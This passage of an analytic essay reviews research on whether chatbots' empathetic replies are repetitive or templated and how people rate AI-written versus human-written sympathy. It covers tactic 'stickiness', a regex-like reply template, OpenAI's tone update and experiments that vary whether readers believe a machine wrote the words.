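| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

The chatbots' stickiness was about twice that of the human supporters. The chatbot figures come from three models that date from 2023 or earlier and are now several generations old.

Zhan and colleagues emphasise that standard measures of similarity don't detect this repetition. That is true of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. By this measure, the chatbots were no more repetitive than the human supporters, who scored slightly higher. BERTScore may not be sensitive enough to detect repeated tactics. Or the content of the chatbots' replies may have changed from turn to turn about as much as people's did, while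 their structure stayed the same.

Consecutive chatbot replies overlapped in wording four to five times as much as consecutive human replies, as measured by shared word pairs. This gap is wider in relative terms than the gap in stickiness. It is also arguably more relevant to the argument from repetition, which depends on users noticing the same phrases coming back.

### A worked example

One of the paper's examples shows how stickiness works. A human supporter has been encouraging someone to see a doctor about feeling detached and overworked. The supporter writes that the doctor will recommend a therapist, and that therapists now also work online, so there is no need to be anxious. The labelling model assigns two tactics to this message, information and advice.

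Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, writes the next reply. It praises the person for the work they are already doing, suggests taking things one step at a time, and tells them they are not alone. The reply's labels are empowerment, paraphrasing, advice, assistance and validation. The previous message used two tactics, advice and information, and only advice is repeated, so the stickiness for this pair of turns is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50. The paper's three-figure averages come from many such pairs.

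The calculation does not account for wording. A chatbot that twice wrote "I understand how you feel", which could be said to anybody, would have repeated validation. So would one that responded to the woman's own situation both times, telling her first that it is frightening to hear the front door at night and later that anyone would be exhausted after a week of it.

Stickiness can also be high when the supporter is listening closely. In another of the paper's examples, a human supporter talks to someone who has felt detached since being promoted. The supporter asks a question in each of the first five messages, such as how long this has lasted or whether any part of the new job is still enjoyable, and most of the questions follow from what the person has just said. Across the four pairs of turns, four of seven tactics reappear, which gives a stickiness of 0.57, slightly higher than GPT-4's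 average. The chatbot that asked the woman about her front door and her father's walks would also score as highly repetitive, but it gave better evidence of listening than the one that kept telling her it understood.

The labels may make human supporters look more varied than they were. In the conversation about seeing a doctor, the supporter calls themselves "always an open ear" in one message and in the next offers to come over, sit on the couch and watch television. Both fit the definition of assistance, which covers offers to do something for or with the person, but the labelling model marked neither, so the repeated tactic was not counted. The model was trained mainly on AI-written sentences, which made up 80% of the labelled data, and it may be less accurate on people's casual typing. On a separate test with human-written text it did reasonably well, with an average F1 score of 0.80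 (F1 combines missed labels and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). If such misses are common, the true figure for humans is higher than 0.27.

### Whether longer replies explain the gap

A supporter who uses more tactics in each message will repeat more of them by chance. If a supporter picked two of the ten tactics at random for each message, a tactic used in one message would appear again in the next 20% of the time. If they picked five, it would appear again 50% of the time.

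The human supporters wrote about 21 words per message and used an average of 1.97 tactics. Zhan and colleagues asked two small Qwen models to reply in the same conversations, with an ordinary instruction to be empathetic, and the models' replies averaged 70 and 75 words, with 4.49 and 4.65 tactics. Random choice would give a stickiness of about 0.20 for the humans and 0.45 and 0.47 for the two models. The actual figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.57, so chance alone would have produced most of the gap between the humans and the models.

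More extreme versions of the Qwen models show the same pattern. As part of their work on MINT, a training method intended to make chatbots vary their tactics, the researchers trained two of the models to use as many different tactics as possible within each reply. These versions used 8.57 and 8.83 of the ten tactics per reply. Both had a stickiness of 0.86, because with so many tactics in every reply, nearly all of them had to recur.

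The Qwen results also cast doubt on how much of the score reflects a chatbot copying itself. In that test, each model continued a conversation in which a human had written all the supporter's earlier messages, and the paper's examples compare the model's reply with the human's last message. The models had no earlier replies of their own to imitate, but their stickiness was about the same as for the chatbots that had them.

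Zhan and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had used it with how often it appeared when the previous turn had not. If chatbots simply used many tactics in every turn, the two rates should be about the same. The previous turn made little difference for humans, but the researchers describe the gap for chatbots as dramatic.

This is decent evidence that something besides length is involved, provided that the comparison is within one tactic at a time. Mixing tactics together would create a gap by itself. Suppose a chatbot gave advice in 80% of its replies and talked about itself in 5%, regardless of what it did in its last reply. If both tactics were counted together, one that had just appeared would appear again 76% of the time, and one that had been absent would appear 18% of the time. The researchers seem to have looked at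 tactics separately, since they report that the most overused ones, such as advice, were also the stickiest.

Even for a single tactic, such as giving advice, users want different things. Some want practical suggestions throughout a conversation, and others only want to talk. A chatbot that gave both groups what they asked for would seem stuck on advice with the first group and seem to avoid it with the second. The comparison cannot distinguish this responsiveness from mindless repetition.

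The human conversations also differed from the chatbot ones. Zhan and colleagues call them "human–human", but they come from a pilot study by Kumar and colleagues, who list the partner sharing the trouble as not human. Paid volunteers had four minutes to comfort this partner about a problem at work. The chatbot users were real people, many with problems of their own, and had no such time limit. The volunteers also weren't especially good at comforting. An LLM judge scored their messages 2.90 out of 5 for overall empathy, against 3.60 and 3.75 for the two Qwen models. Chatbots probably do repeat their tactics more than people do, but the "twice as much" figure comes from comparing long replies with short, hurried ones.

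### Whether repetition puts users off

This repetition matters mainly if users mind it. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues compared the average stickiness of each of 69 SENSE-7 conversations with the ratings users gave afterwards. Users had scored four statements from 1 to 5, about whether they succeeded in their task, felt engaged, had a positive interaction and would use the chatbot again. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), a version of r that works with rankings instead of raw scores.

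| Rating | Correlation with stickiness (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Would use again | −0.287 | 0.017 |
| Engaged | −0.177 | 0.146 |
| Positive interaction | −0.172 | 0.157 |
| Successful | −0.155 | 0.204 |

Users were less willing to return to chatbots that repeated their tactics more. The link is modest, with repetition accounting for about 8% of the variation in users' ranks on willingness to return. Repetition was more weakly correlated with engagement, the rating that fell in the psychiatric interview experiment, and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

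The researchers ran eight tests, comparing each of the four ratings with stickiness and with the number of new tactics in each turn. Only one result was statistically significant. If the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about 13% of the time, and it would not be significant after the usual correction for eight tests. All four correlations with stickiness point the same way, which is mildly encouraging, but a general liking for the chatbot probably affects all four ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

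Zhan and colleagues call the result "direct evidence that tactic repetition has consequences", which is too strong for a correlation. They report no controls for the length of the replies, the number of turns or the user's problem. Users may dislike long replies, which contain more tactics and so have higher stickiness. Or bad advice may cause both the repetition and the user's unwillingness to return. Someone who gets a useless suggestion will often ask again, and the chatbot will make another suggestion, which makes the transcript repetitive.

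The appendix also doesn't address the central step of the argument, that repetition makes a chatbot seem not to understand, because none of the four statements is about understanding. SENSE-7 includes users' ratings of empathy, so researchers could use the same conversations to check whether stickier chatbots seemed less understanding. A stronger test would assign users at random to repetitive or varied replies of equal length.

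### The phrases OpenAI removed from ChatGPT

OpenAI has already changed ChatGPT in response to complaints about stock reassurance. In March 2026, it announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model and acknowledged that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound "cringe" or overbearing and could make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). The new version was meant to use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

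Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* describes the complaints behind the update. Reddit users said they felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. One remarked that nobody in history had ever calmed down because someone told them to. Some had cancelled their subscriptions.

The problem was mainly reassurance that nobody needed. OpenAI's example is a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." This is the first sentence of the first reply, so the problem cannot be repetition within the conversation. The user had not suggested they were broken, and the model introduces the idea by denying it.

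Repeating the same wording across conversations probably made things worse. Entrepreneur refers to "constant reminders" to take a breath, and people who compare their conversations on Reddit can discover that ChatGPT comforts strangers with the same phrases. But neither source reports how often the phrases occurred, or whether users minded them the first time. The complaints also come from people annoyed enough to post, and those who found the phrases soothing had less reason to write.

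OpenAI's example suggests that the company changed the manner of the reassurance more than the amount. The new model's reply opens with the point that many people struggle with dating in the city and that "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them". A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and near the end the reply describes the cause as "Not a personal failure". The new opening is a general observation about other people, whereas the old one was a presumption about what the user feared. That may well be less irritating, but if users had objected to repeated reassurance, it would be a strange improvement, because the new reply still repeats it.

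OpenAI said that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow do not always show up in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Tests of empathy could miss such problems too. A rater who sees one reply and has to say whether it validates the user's feelings will probably give credit for "you're not broken", because the rater does not have to judge whether the user needed to hear it. A single-turn rating also cannot reflect how many other people received the same sentence.

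The announcement lists tone among the new model's remaining limitations, and OpenAI promises to keep monitoring feedback. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in the settings, which makes sense if people disagree about how much reassurance they want. The announcement reports that the new model makes factual errors 26.8% less often on one test with web search, but it gives no comparable figure for tone. The update shows that OpenAI took the complaints seriously, but without such a figure we can't tell whether users felt better understood once the phrases were gone.

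## The view that people like the formula

Some researchers suspect that the formula is part of what people like about AI-written sympathy. Readers who don't know who wrote a supportive reply tend to rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones, even though the AI-written replies resemble each other far more. If formulaic sympathy convinced people that nobody was listening, they should give those replies low empathy ratings.

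### How often AI replies come out ahead

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. It covers 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. In the most common design, people and language models wrote replies to short descriptions of someone's trouble, and other people rated the replies. All 19 effect sizes favoured the AI-written replies, averaging 0.54 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d that corrects for small samples. At that size, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

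*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with health workers, mostly on questions from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings. Pooled data from 13 studies (not quite the same 13) gave a standardised difference of 0.87, or about two points on a ten-point scale. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reached a similar result from eight studies, but the first review had already included at least two of them, so the second adds little independent evidence.

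The results behind this average vary widely. The gap ranged from 2.08 in favour of AI, for replies to patients' complaints, to 0.99 in favour of humans, for dermatology questions. The only study that used a validated empathy questionnaire found the smallest advantage for AI, at 0.15. Health workers replied to their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two studies, the dermatology study and one that favoured AI by 0.48. The AI advantage may therefore depend partly on asking professionals to answer strangers.

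Newer models can also be rated less empathetic than clinicians. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 people read discharge texts from emergency eye care and rated the clinician's text 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's 3.97.

The reviews mostly concern perceived empathy as a whole. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* measured its parts separately, with 43 licensed mental health clinicians rating AI and expert answers to letters in a newspaper advice column. The AI's answers scored significantly higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and for motivational empathy, the wish to help (3.66 against 3.27). They also scored higher for cognitive empathy, the part closest to perceived understanding (3.67 against 3.39), but that difference could have been due to chance. The three differences are similar in size, so this is weak evidence that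 AI does worse at seeming to understand than at seeming to care.

### Ten tactics

High ratings do not reveal what people like about the replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the text itself. They started with supportive behaviours from earlier research, then revised the list while labelling real replies. They ended up with ten tactics, shown here with invented replies to the woman whose father has dementia:

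| Tactic | Letter in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be exhausted." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "So he gets up at three and tries the front door." |
| Empowerment | E | "You're coping really well." |
| Reappraisal | R | "He isn't doing it to upset you." |
| Advice | A | "You could put an alarm on the door." |
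| Information | I | "People with dementia are often restless at night." |
| Questioning | – | "Can you hear the door from your bedroom?" |
| Self-disclosure | – | "My mother did the same." |
| Assistance | – | "I could sit with him on Tuesday." |

The researchers dropped a few tactics that rarely appeared, such as thanking people for sharing, praying for them or calling them "babe". The remaining ten covered more than 97% of the text in the first study and more than 99% in the second.

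### Two studies of supportive replies

For Study 1, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 101 Reddit posts from people who wanted support with relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, or mental health. They hired people with degrees in psychology or related subjects to reply, and kept 290 replies from 27 of them. Three language models wrote another 303. Human annotators labelled the tactics in each reply, and 500 online raters scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

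The models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers 3.71. The standardised gaps were between 0.37 and 0.45, somewhat smaller than the average in either review. The raters also found the models' replies more appropriate.

Study 2 used 1,000 other Reddit posts. The human reply to each post was its most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. Three newer models wrote 2,962 replies, and a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the tactics. Nobody rated these replies for empathy, so all the evidence that people like templated replies comes from Study 1.

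| Writer | Average words | Rated empathy (1 to 5) | Replies matching the template | Share of a matching reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | | |
| People with psychology degrees | 234 | 3.71 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| **Study 2** | | | | |
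| Reddit commenters | 183 | – | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 179 | – | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | – | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | – | 59.9% | 81.1% |

All six models are now well behind the best available. The newer model in each family matched the template less often than the older one, and the difference was largest for Qwen. This may not mean that newer models use the formula less. The researchers fitted the template to the Study 1 replies, so a looser fit elsewhere was likely. Claude's labels also agreed only moderately with the human annotators' labels (an average F1 of 0.70, and 0.59 for validation), and a wrong label can prevent a match.

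### The template, and one reply that follows it

To look for a template, Gueorguieva and colleagues turned each reply into a string of letters, one for each tactic in order, and counted the same tactic twice in a row as one. They then searched for a pattern that would fit many replies and cover as much of each as possible. The longest version was:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

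The first symbol marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean any of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more, and a question mark means the item is optional. A matching reply may begin with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases or validates, perhaps adds another emotional expression or some encouragement, and moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. After that it alternates between comforting the person and giving practical help. A shorter reply also counts if the whole reply follows the first part of this pattern.

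The paper illustrates this with GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply opens with "I'm really sorry to hear that" (X) and restates the problem (P). It says it is understandable (V) to feel passionate about something enjoyable (P), but concerning (X) that this leads to self-harm (P). It then praises the person for recognising the danger and gives six numbered suggestions, including time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, most with a reason. The fourth suggestion includes a second round of comfort, a reminder that everybody has bad luck and that losing is okay (R), before the advice resumes. The template covers 80.8% of the reply, apparently 21 of 26 labelled passages, and stops fitting shortly before the end.

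The template is less rigid than it looks. After the opening, it alternates between two groups of tactics, one with A, I and P and the other with V, X, E and R. Any sequence of those seven letters fits this description, so their order hardly matters. A reply that broke the pattern would usually do so by including one of the other three tactics, which are a question, an offer of help and a personal story. The models' replies were therefore alike mainly in how they began and in which tactics they left out.

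This helps explain why so few Reddit comments matched the template. Commenters told a personal story in 68.2% of replies, whereas the models in Study 1 never did, perhaps because a chatbot that claimed a similar childhood would be lying. But most comments already differed from the template at the opening. Only 11.7% matched even its shortest version, which covers the opening and the first stretch of advice, information or paraphrasing.

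The people with psychology degrees wrote much more like the models. They paraphrased in 91.0% of their replies and gave advice in 88.6%, and their most common tactics were almost the same as the models'. Their training may have taught them a similar formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues also admit that a few may have secretly used AI. If so, the true figure for human writers would be below 40%.

### Why a formula might work

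Following a template is different from repeating an empathy phrase. "I'm really sorry to hear that" would fit almost anyone, but the rest of the opening to the angry player would make no sense to someone who had just lost a job. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that these replies are unlike an automated voicemail message because they refer to what the person wrote. So the argument that stock sentences are no evidence of understanding does not apply to most of a templated reply. An accurate paraphrase is some evidence that the chatbot has registered the problem, even if the chatbot paraphrases every user's message.

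Putting the paraphrase and validation first may also help the advice, because someone who has just read a fair summary of their problem has more reason to trust what comes next than someone who gets suggestions straight away. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong said that AI "has learned all the right things to say". The article compares typical AI replies to the techniques that counselling courses teach.

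There is some evidence that these techniques contribute to the ratings. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers thought AI replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care, and that this partly explained why they rated the AI as more compassionate. But the same readers gave all these ratings, so a general liking for a reply could have produced much the same result.

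Another advantage of templated replies is that they contain both comfort and advice. Some people want one and some want the other, so a reply with both is unlikely to disappoint either group badly. Human replies are less predictable. One might offer a moving personal story but no advice, which could delight one reader and irritate another. A templated reply can therefore get a higher average rating even if it is no one's favourite.

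Thornton makes a related argument in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), comparing AI empathy to the wisdom of the crowd. When hundreds of people at a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight in 1906, their average was very close to the true weight because their errors cancelled out. A language model learns from a vast number of people comforting one another, and Thornton thinks combining their efforts "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses" (Association for Psychological Science). If that is right, the template and the high ratings have the same cause, because averaging many replies removes both their blunders and their individuality.

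Finally, the template isn't visible in a single reply, because one AI reply looks about as varied as a human one. In Study 1, the models used between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics per reply, and the human writers used 5.5.

### ChatGPT against a less repetitive model

An earlier comparison also found high empathy ratings for formulaic replies. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, EmpRL, to match the level of empathy in human replies. Three graduate students from the research team rated replies from EmpRL and other models, including ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), in 100 conversations without knowing which model had written each reply.

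Ma and colleagues found that ChatGPT restated the emotion and then added some information in 47.0% of its replies, and warned that users might find this pattern monotonous. ChatGPT nevertheless scored 4.19 out of 5 for empathy, against 3.73 for EmpRL. When the students chose between the two models' replies, they preferred ChatGPT's in 44 conversations and EmpRL's in 10, and called the rest a tie.

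In one example, a well-known brand was closing down. ChatGPT's reply agreed that this was sad and expressed hope that the employees had found new jobs. EmpRL's reply was "Ouch! You must be really sorry", along with a question about whether there was somewhere else to take the children. The second reply avoids the pattern, but few people would find it more comforting.

This shows that a chatbot can use a formula and still score highly, but not that the formula helped. ChatGPT was a far larger model than EmpRL and wrote better replies in general, scoring 0.60 points higher for relevance and 0.40 higher for fluency, so the formula isn't needed to explain its 0.46-point lead for empathy. Ma and colleagues don't report whether the ChatGPT replies that followed the pattern scored higher or lower than its other replies.

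### Whether the template causes the liking

The larger study also lacks this comparison. Gueorguieva and colleagues showed that models usually follow the template and that raters like the models' replies. But raters might like the replies for some other reason, and might like them just as much without the template.

The researchers could check this with ratings they already have, by comparing the roughly 40% of human replies in Study 1 that matched the template with the 60% that didn't. If the template accounted for the whole gap between humans and models, the averages imply that matching replies would score about 4.3, whoever wrote them, and the others about 3.3. That would be a very large effect, since the typical spread of scores was only a little more than one point. The template may well explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

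Length could also explain the higher ratings, since readers may take a long reply as a sign of effort. Two of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed found that chatbots seemed less empathic when they had to be brief. In one, on breast reconstruction, the chatbot's short replies did not score significantly higher than the clinicians'. But length cannot explain Study 1, where Llama's replies averaged 147 words and still outscored human replies that averaged 234.

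Fluency is harder to rule out because nobody rated it in Study 1. Models seldom misspell words or write incoherent sentences, and polished writing may seem more considerate.

The instructions could also have affected the ratings. The human writers had to reply as a close friend, while the models had to act as a "peer supporter". A close friend can be blunt or jokey in ways that look out of place under a stranger's post, and the raters read the replies as strangers.

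In the health studies, the human writers may have focused on giving correct answers and put less effort into sounding kind. In one well-known comparison, raters judged 4.6% of doctors' answers to medical questions on a public forum empathetic, compared with 45.1% of ChatGPT's. A chatbot could outscore such answers on empathy without using a formula.

The Reddit comments in Study 2 are some evidence against the view that people like the template. Each was the most upvoted comment of sufficient length on its post, so readers evidently liked it, yet almost 94% did not match the template. But people upvote comments for many reasons besides empathy, including humour and agreement. If hardly anyone on Reddit writes in the templated style, templated comments will seldom get the most upvotes, whether or not readers like them. A fairer test would compare upvotes for the few templated comments with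 upvotes for other comments on the same posts.

A direct test would have one model write two replies to each post, with the same facts and length, but only one following the template. If raters still preferred the templated reply, the template itself would explain some of their preference.

### Reading the formula more than once

Gueorguieva and colleagues call the replies "clichéd" and predict that their cadence, though easy to miss the first few times, "will become noticeable after multiple interactions". They did not test this. Each rater saw only four to eight replies, some of them written by humans and each responding to a different person's post. Even so, the researchers could check whether raters scored the last AI replies they read lower than the first.

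The students who rated ChatGPT and EmpRL saw much more of the formula. They read 100 of ChatGPT's replies, nearly half of which followed the same pattern, and still gave it the highest empathy score of any model. However, they judged each reply against its own conversation, and none of the replies was addressed to them. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may tire of the pattern sooner. They might instead grow used to it, and Gueorguieva and colleagues wonder whether people will come to expect the same style of support from one another.

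The volunteers in the psychiatric interview experiment did encounter the same phrases repeatedly in a single conversation, and they rated empathy higher, as one would expect if people like the formula. But they also rated engagement lower. Raters in Study 1 scored only empathy and appropriateness, not whether they would want to keep talking to the writer, so a formula could keep getting high empathy ratings from people who had lost interest in the conversation.

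## The view that people discount empathy from a machine

Most of the raters who preferred AI-written sympathy did not know that a machine had written it, but people who use a chatbot nearly always know. Some researchers think this knowledge matters more than the wording. In their view, sympathy from a machine is worth less, however well phrased, because the machine has no feelings to share and makes no effort. If they are right, "I understand your feelings" would sound hollow the first time a chatbot wrote it, and varying the words would not help much.

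### Feelings and effort

The older argument for this view is that computers have no feelings to express. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, quotes a 2002 paper by Klein and colleagues, who thought it problematic to give computers emotional expressions because sympathy "really is an expression of feeling". "I'm so sorry" is only true if somebody is sorry, whereas advice to put an alarm on the front door can be good whoever gives it. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather applied the point to medicine in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022), arguing that good care needs empathy that someone actually feels, so better engineering cannot make up for its absence.

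The psychologist Anat Perry emphasised effort in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). As Joshua Wenger, who studies how people respond to AI empathy, summarises her argument in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), people use up emotional resources when they comfort someone, which signals that the other person matters to them. A friend who stays on the phone until four in the morning with the woman whose father wanders gives up a night's sleep for her, while a chatbot gives up nothing and would do the same for anyone.

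The argument from repetition was about whether a chatbot's words depend on what the user wrote. Perry's argument applies even when they do, because an attentive, original reply still takes a machine no effort.

If people think as Perry does, they should rate the same words lower when they believe a machine wrote them. The drop should be largest for claims to feel or care, and smaller for perceived understanding, since a machine might work out what is wrong without feeling anything.

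### The same words with different labels

Perry helped run the nine studies mentioned earlier, in which identical AI-generated messages got higher ratings when they were labelled as human. In these studies, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants received replies to their own emotional situations. The human label raised ratings across different language models, reply lengths and waiting times.

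Zhao (2025) describes the first of these experiments in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing back. All the replies came from GPT-4. Labeling the reply as human raised empathy ratings by d = 0.34.

Zhao repeated the experiment for a university class, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and analyzing data from 272 participants. The gap was somewhat larger (d = 0.47), with average ratings of 9.15 out of 10 for the human label and 8.46 for the AI label. So people gave lower ratings when they knew a machine had written the words, but they still rated them as very empathic.

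The evidence also supports the prediction about the parts of empathy fairly well. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared emotion and care accounted for most of the effect. In Zhao's data, the label significantly affected ratings of shared feeling and of the wish to help, but not ratings of understanding. Zhao does not report whether these effects differed significantly from each other, so the replication alone would be weak evidence.

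These experiments keep the text constant, so they cannot show how much the label matters compared with the wording. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both. They used 65 medical questions from a public forum, each paired with a doctor's reply and a ChatGPT reply. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some readers the truth about who had written the reply and misled the others.

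| Average rated empathy (1 to 5) | Reader believed a chatbot wrote it | Reader believed a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor's reply | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Replacing a doctor's words with ChatGPT's raised the rating by about 1.0 points, and replacing the chatbot label with the doctor label raised it by about 0.3. The label made about the same difference to either text. Readers still rated ChatGPT's replies well above doctors' replies when both were labeled correctly.

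Ruben and colleagues describe both effects as large, with a partial eta squared of 0.60 for the actual author and 0.17 for the believed one, where they count anything above 0.14 as large. However, they seem to have analysed average ratings for each question, which removes much of the disagreement between readers and makes any effect look larger. The differences in points are a better guide to what one reader would notice.

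The exclusions may also have skewed the sample. The researchers dropped people who failed a check, including anyone who misremembered the stated author, which left 978 readers who believed the author was a doctor and only 476 who believed it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal, the chatbot label was much harder to remember or accept, and the people who did accept it may not be typical.

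Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used the same crossed design with people who had described a situation of their own. AI-generated replies made them feel more heard than replies from untrained humans, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the two effects essentially cancelled out.

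The label therefore eliminated the AI's advantage in one experiment and barely reduced it in the other. The human replies may explain this difference. Ruben and colleagues had trained coders rate the texts from 1 to 3 without knowing who wrote them, and the doctors scored 2.42 for seeming rushed, against 1.11 for ChatGPT. Readers might mind a machine's reply less when the doctor's seems rushed. Who was rating may matter too. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found that the AI kept its lead even when outside readers knew who had written each reply, whereas *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans only when it was labelled as human.

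### Distrust of feelings, or of AI in general

People may give lower empathy ratings under an AI label because they think less of anything a machine produces, rather than because they are thinking about feelings or effort. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated medical advice as both less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they believed it came from AI. They rated advice no higher when they believed a human had written it with AI's help than when they believed AI had written it alone.

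In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, readers who believed a chatbot had written the reply also gave it lower ratings for trust, information quality and overall quality. Doubting a chatbot's medical information is different from objecting to its lack of emotion, so at least part of the discount on empathy is probably general distrust, which may fade. According to USC Marshall, people with a positive view of AI marked its replies down less.

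Rubin and colleagues found that the label matters most for shared feeling and care, which general distrust cannot easily explain. Seitz's experiment gives more detailed evidence on this because it compares several things a chatbot might say.

### Which expressions of empathy seem fake

Seitz asked 355 people to imagine having a chest pain that spread to their arms. They then answered questions from a scripted health chatbot, mostly by pressing buttons, and learned that the likeliest cause was muscular tension. One version of the chatbot expressed no empathy. The others were identical except that each added one kind of statement, three or four times per conversation:

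- Claims to understand or share the feeling, such as "I can well understand your concerns" and "I can empathize well with your situation now".
- Sympathy, such as "I am sorry to hear that" and "I feel sorry for you".
- Offers of practical support, such as "I will give my best to help you".

Participants rated the chatbot's warmth and authenticity on seven-point scales. The five authenticity statements covered whether the chatbot pretended to be something it was not, seemed to be faking, wrote messages that seemed put-on, play-acted to please patients, and had a credible style. They measure sincerity well enough, but none covers whether users think the sympathy is meant for them, which is also part of perceived authenticity.

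In a second study, with 345 people, the chatbots had a name, Jan, and a photograph of a male doctor. In a third study, 361 people watched a video of a text conversation in which a human doctor used nearly the same script.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Chatbot: warmth | Chatbot: authenticity | "Jan": warmth | "Jan": authenticity | Human doctor: warmth | Human doctor: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
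| No empathy | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Understanding or sharing | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Sympathy | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Practical support | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |

Every kind of empathetic statement made both the chatbots and the doctor seem warmer, but only the chatbots seemed less authentic as a result. The plain chatbot's authenticity rating fell by a full point when it claimed to understand or share a feeling, and by almost as much when it expressed sympathy. The rating fell by about half a point when it offered practical support, although people found these offers just as warm.

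Seitz explains the difference with research showing that people credit machines with some ability to think and plan but hardly any ability to feel. "I feel sorry for you" sounds fake from a machine because it expresses a feeling. People find "I will give my best to help you" easier to believe because it expresses only an intention, which is closer to what they expect from a machine.

This explanation fits the sympathetic statements better than it fits the first group. "I can well understand your concerns" is, on its face, a claim about thinking, and by Seitz's reasoning people should find it fairly believable. Seitz combined this kind of claim with claims to share a feeling because the two are hard to separate in writing, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm. This is unfortunate because the phrase that Chen and colleagues blamed, "I understand your feelings", could be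 either kind of claim.

The authenticity score for practical support hardly changed between the two studies (4.90 and 4.82). With Jan, it was not significantly lower than the score for the version without empathy, mainly because that version's score fell from 5.45 to 4.97. Presumably, a chatbot with a doctor's face already looks as though it is pretending.

The most important comparison for the argument about repetition is with the human doctor, who used the same stock phrases as often as the chatbot. Viewers rated the doctor as no less authentic when using these phrases than when expressing no empathy. If generic wording or repetition were enough to make sympathy seem insincere, the doctor's rating should have fallen too.

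The comparison is imperfect because people took part in the chatbot conversations but only watched the doctor's, and a phrase may grate more when it interrupts one's own answers. Seitz also excluded 61 people who thought the doctor in the video was a chatbot. This was reasonable, since the study depended on people knowing the doctor was human, but some of them may have made the mistake because the repeated phrases sounded robotic.

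Seitz also asked whether participants would trust the chatbot and use it again. The extra warmth raised these ratings and the loss of authenticity lowered them, and none of the statements made a significant difference overall. This is partly similar to the psychiatric interview experiment, where the same instructions raised one rating and lowered another. But Seitz did not measure engagement, and willingness to use the chatbot did not fall. The loss of authenticity could explain a net fall only if it outweighed the gain in warmth, which it did not do here.

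### People who rate the machine higher and choose the human

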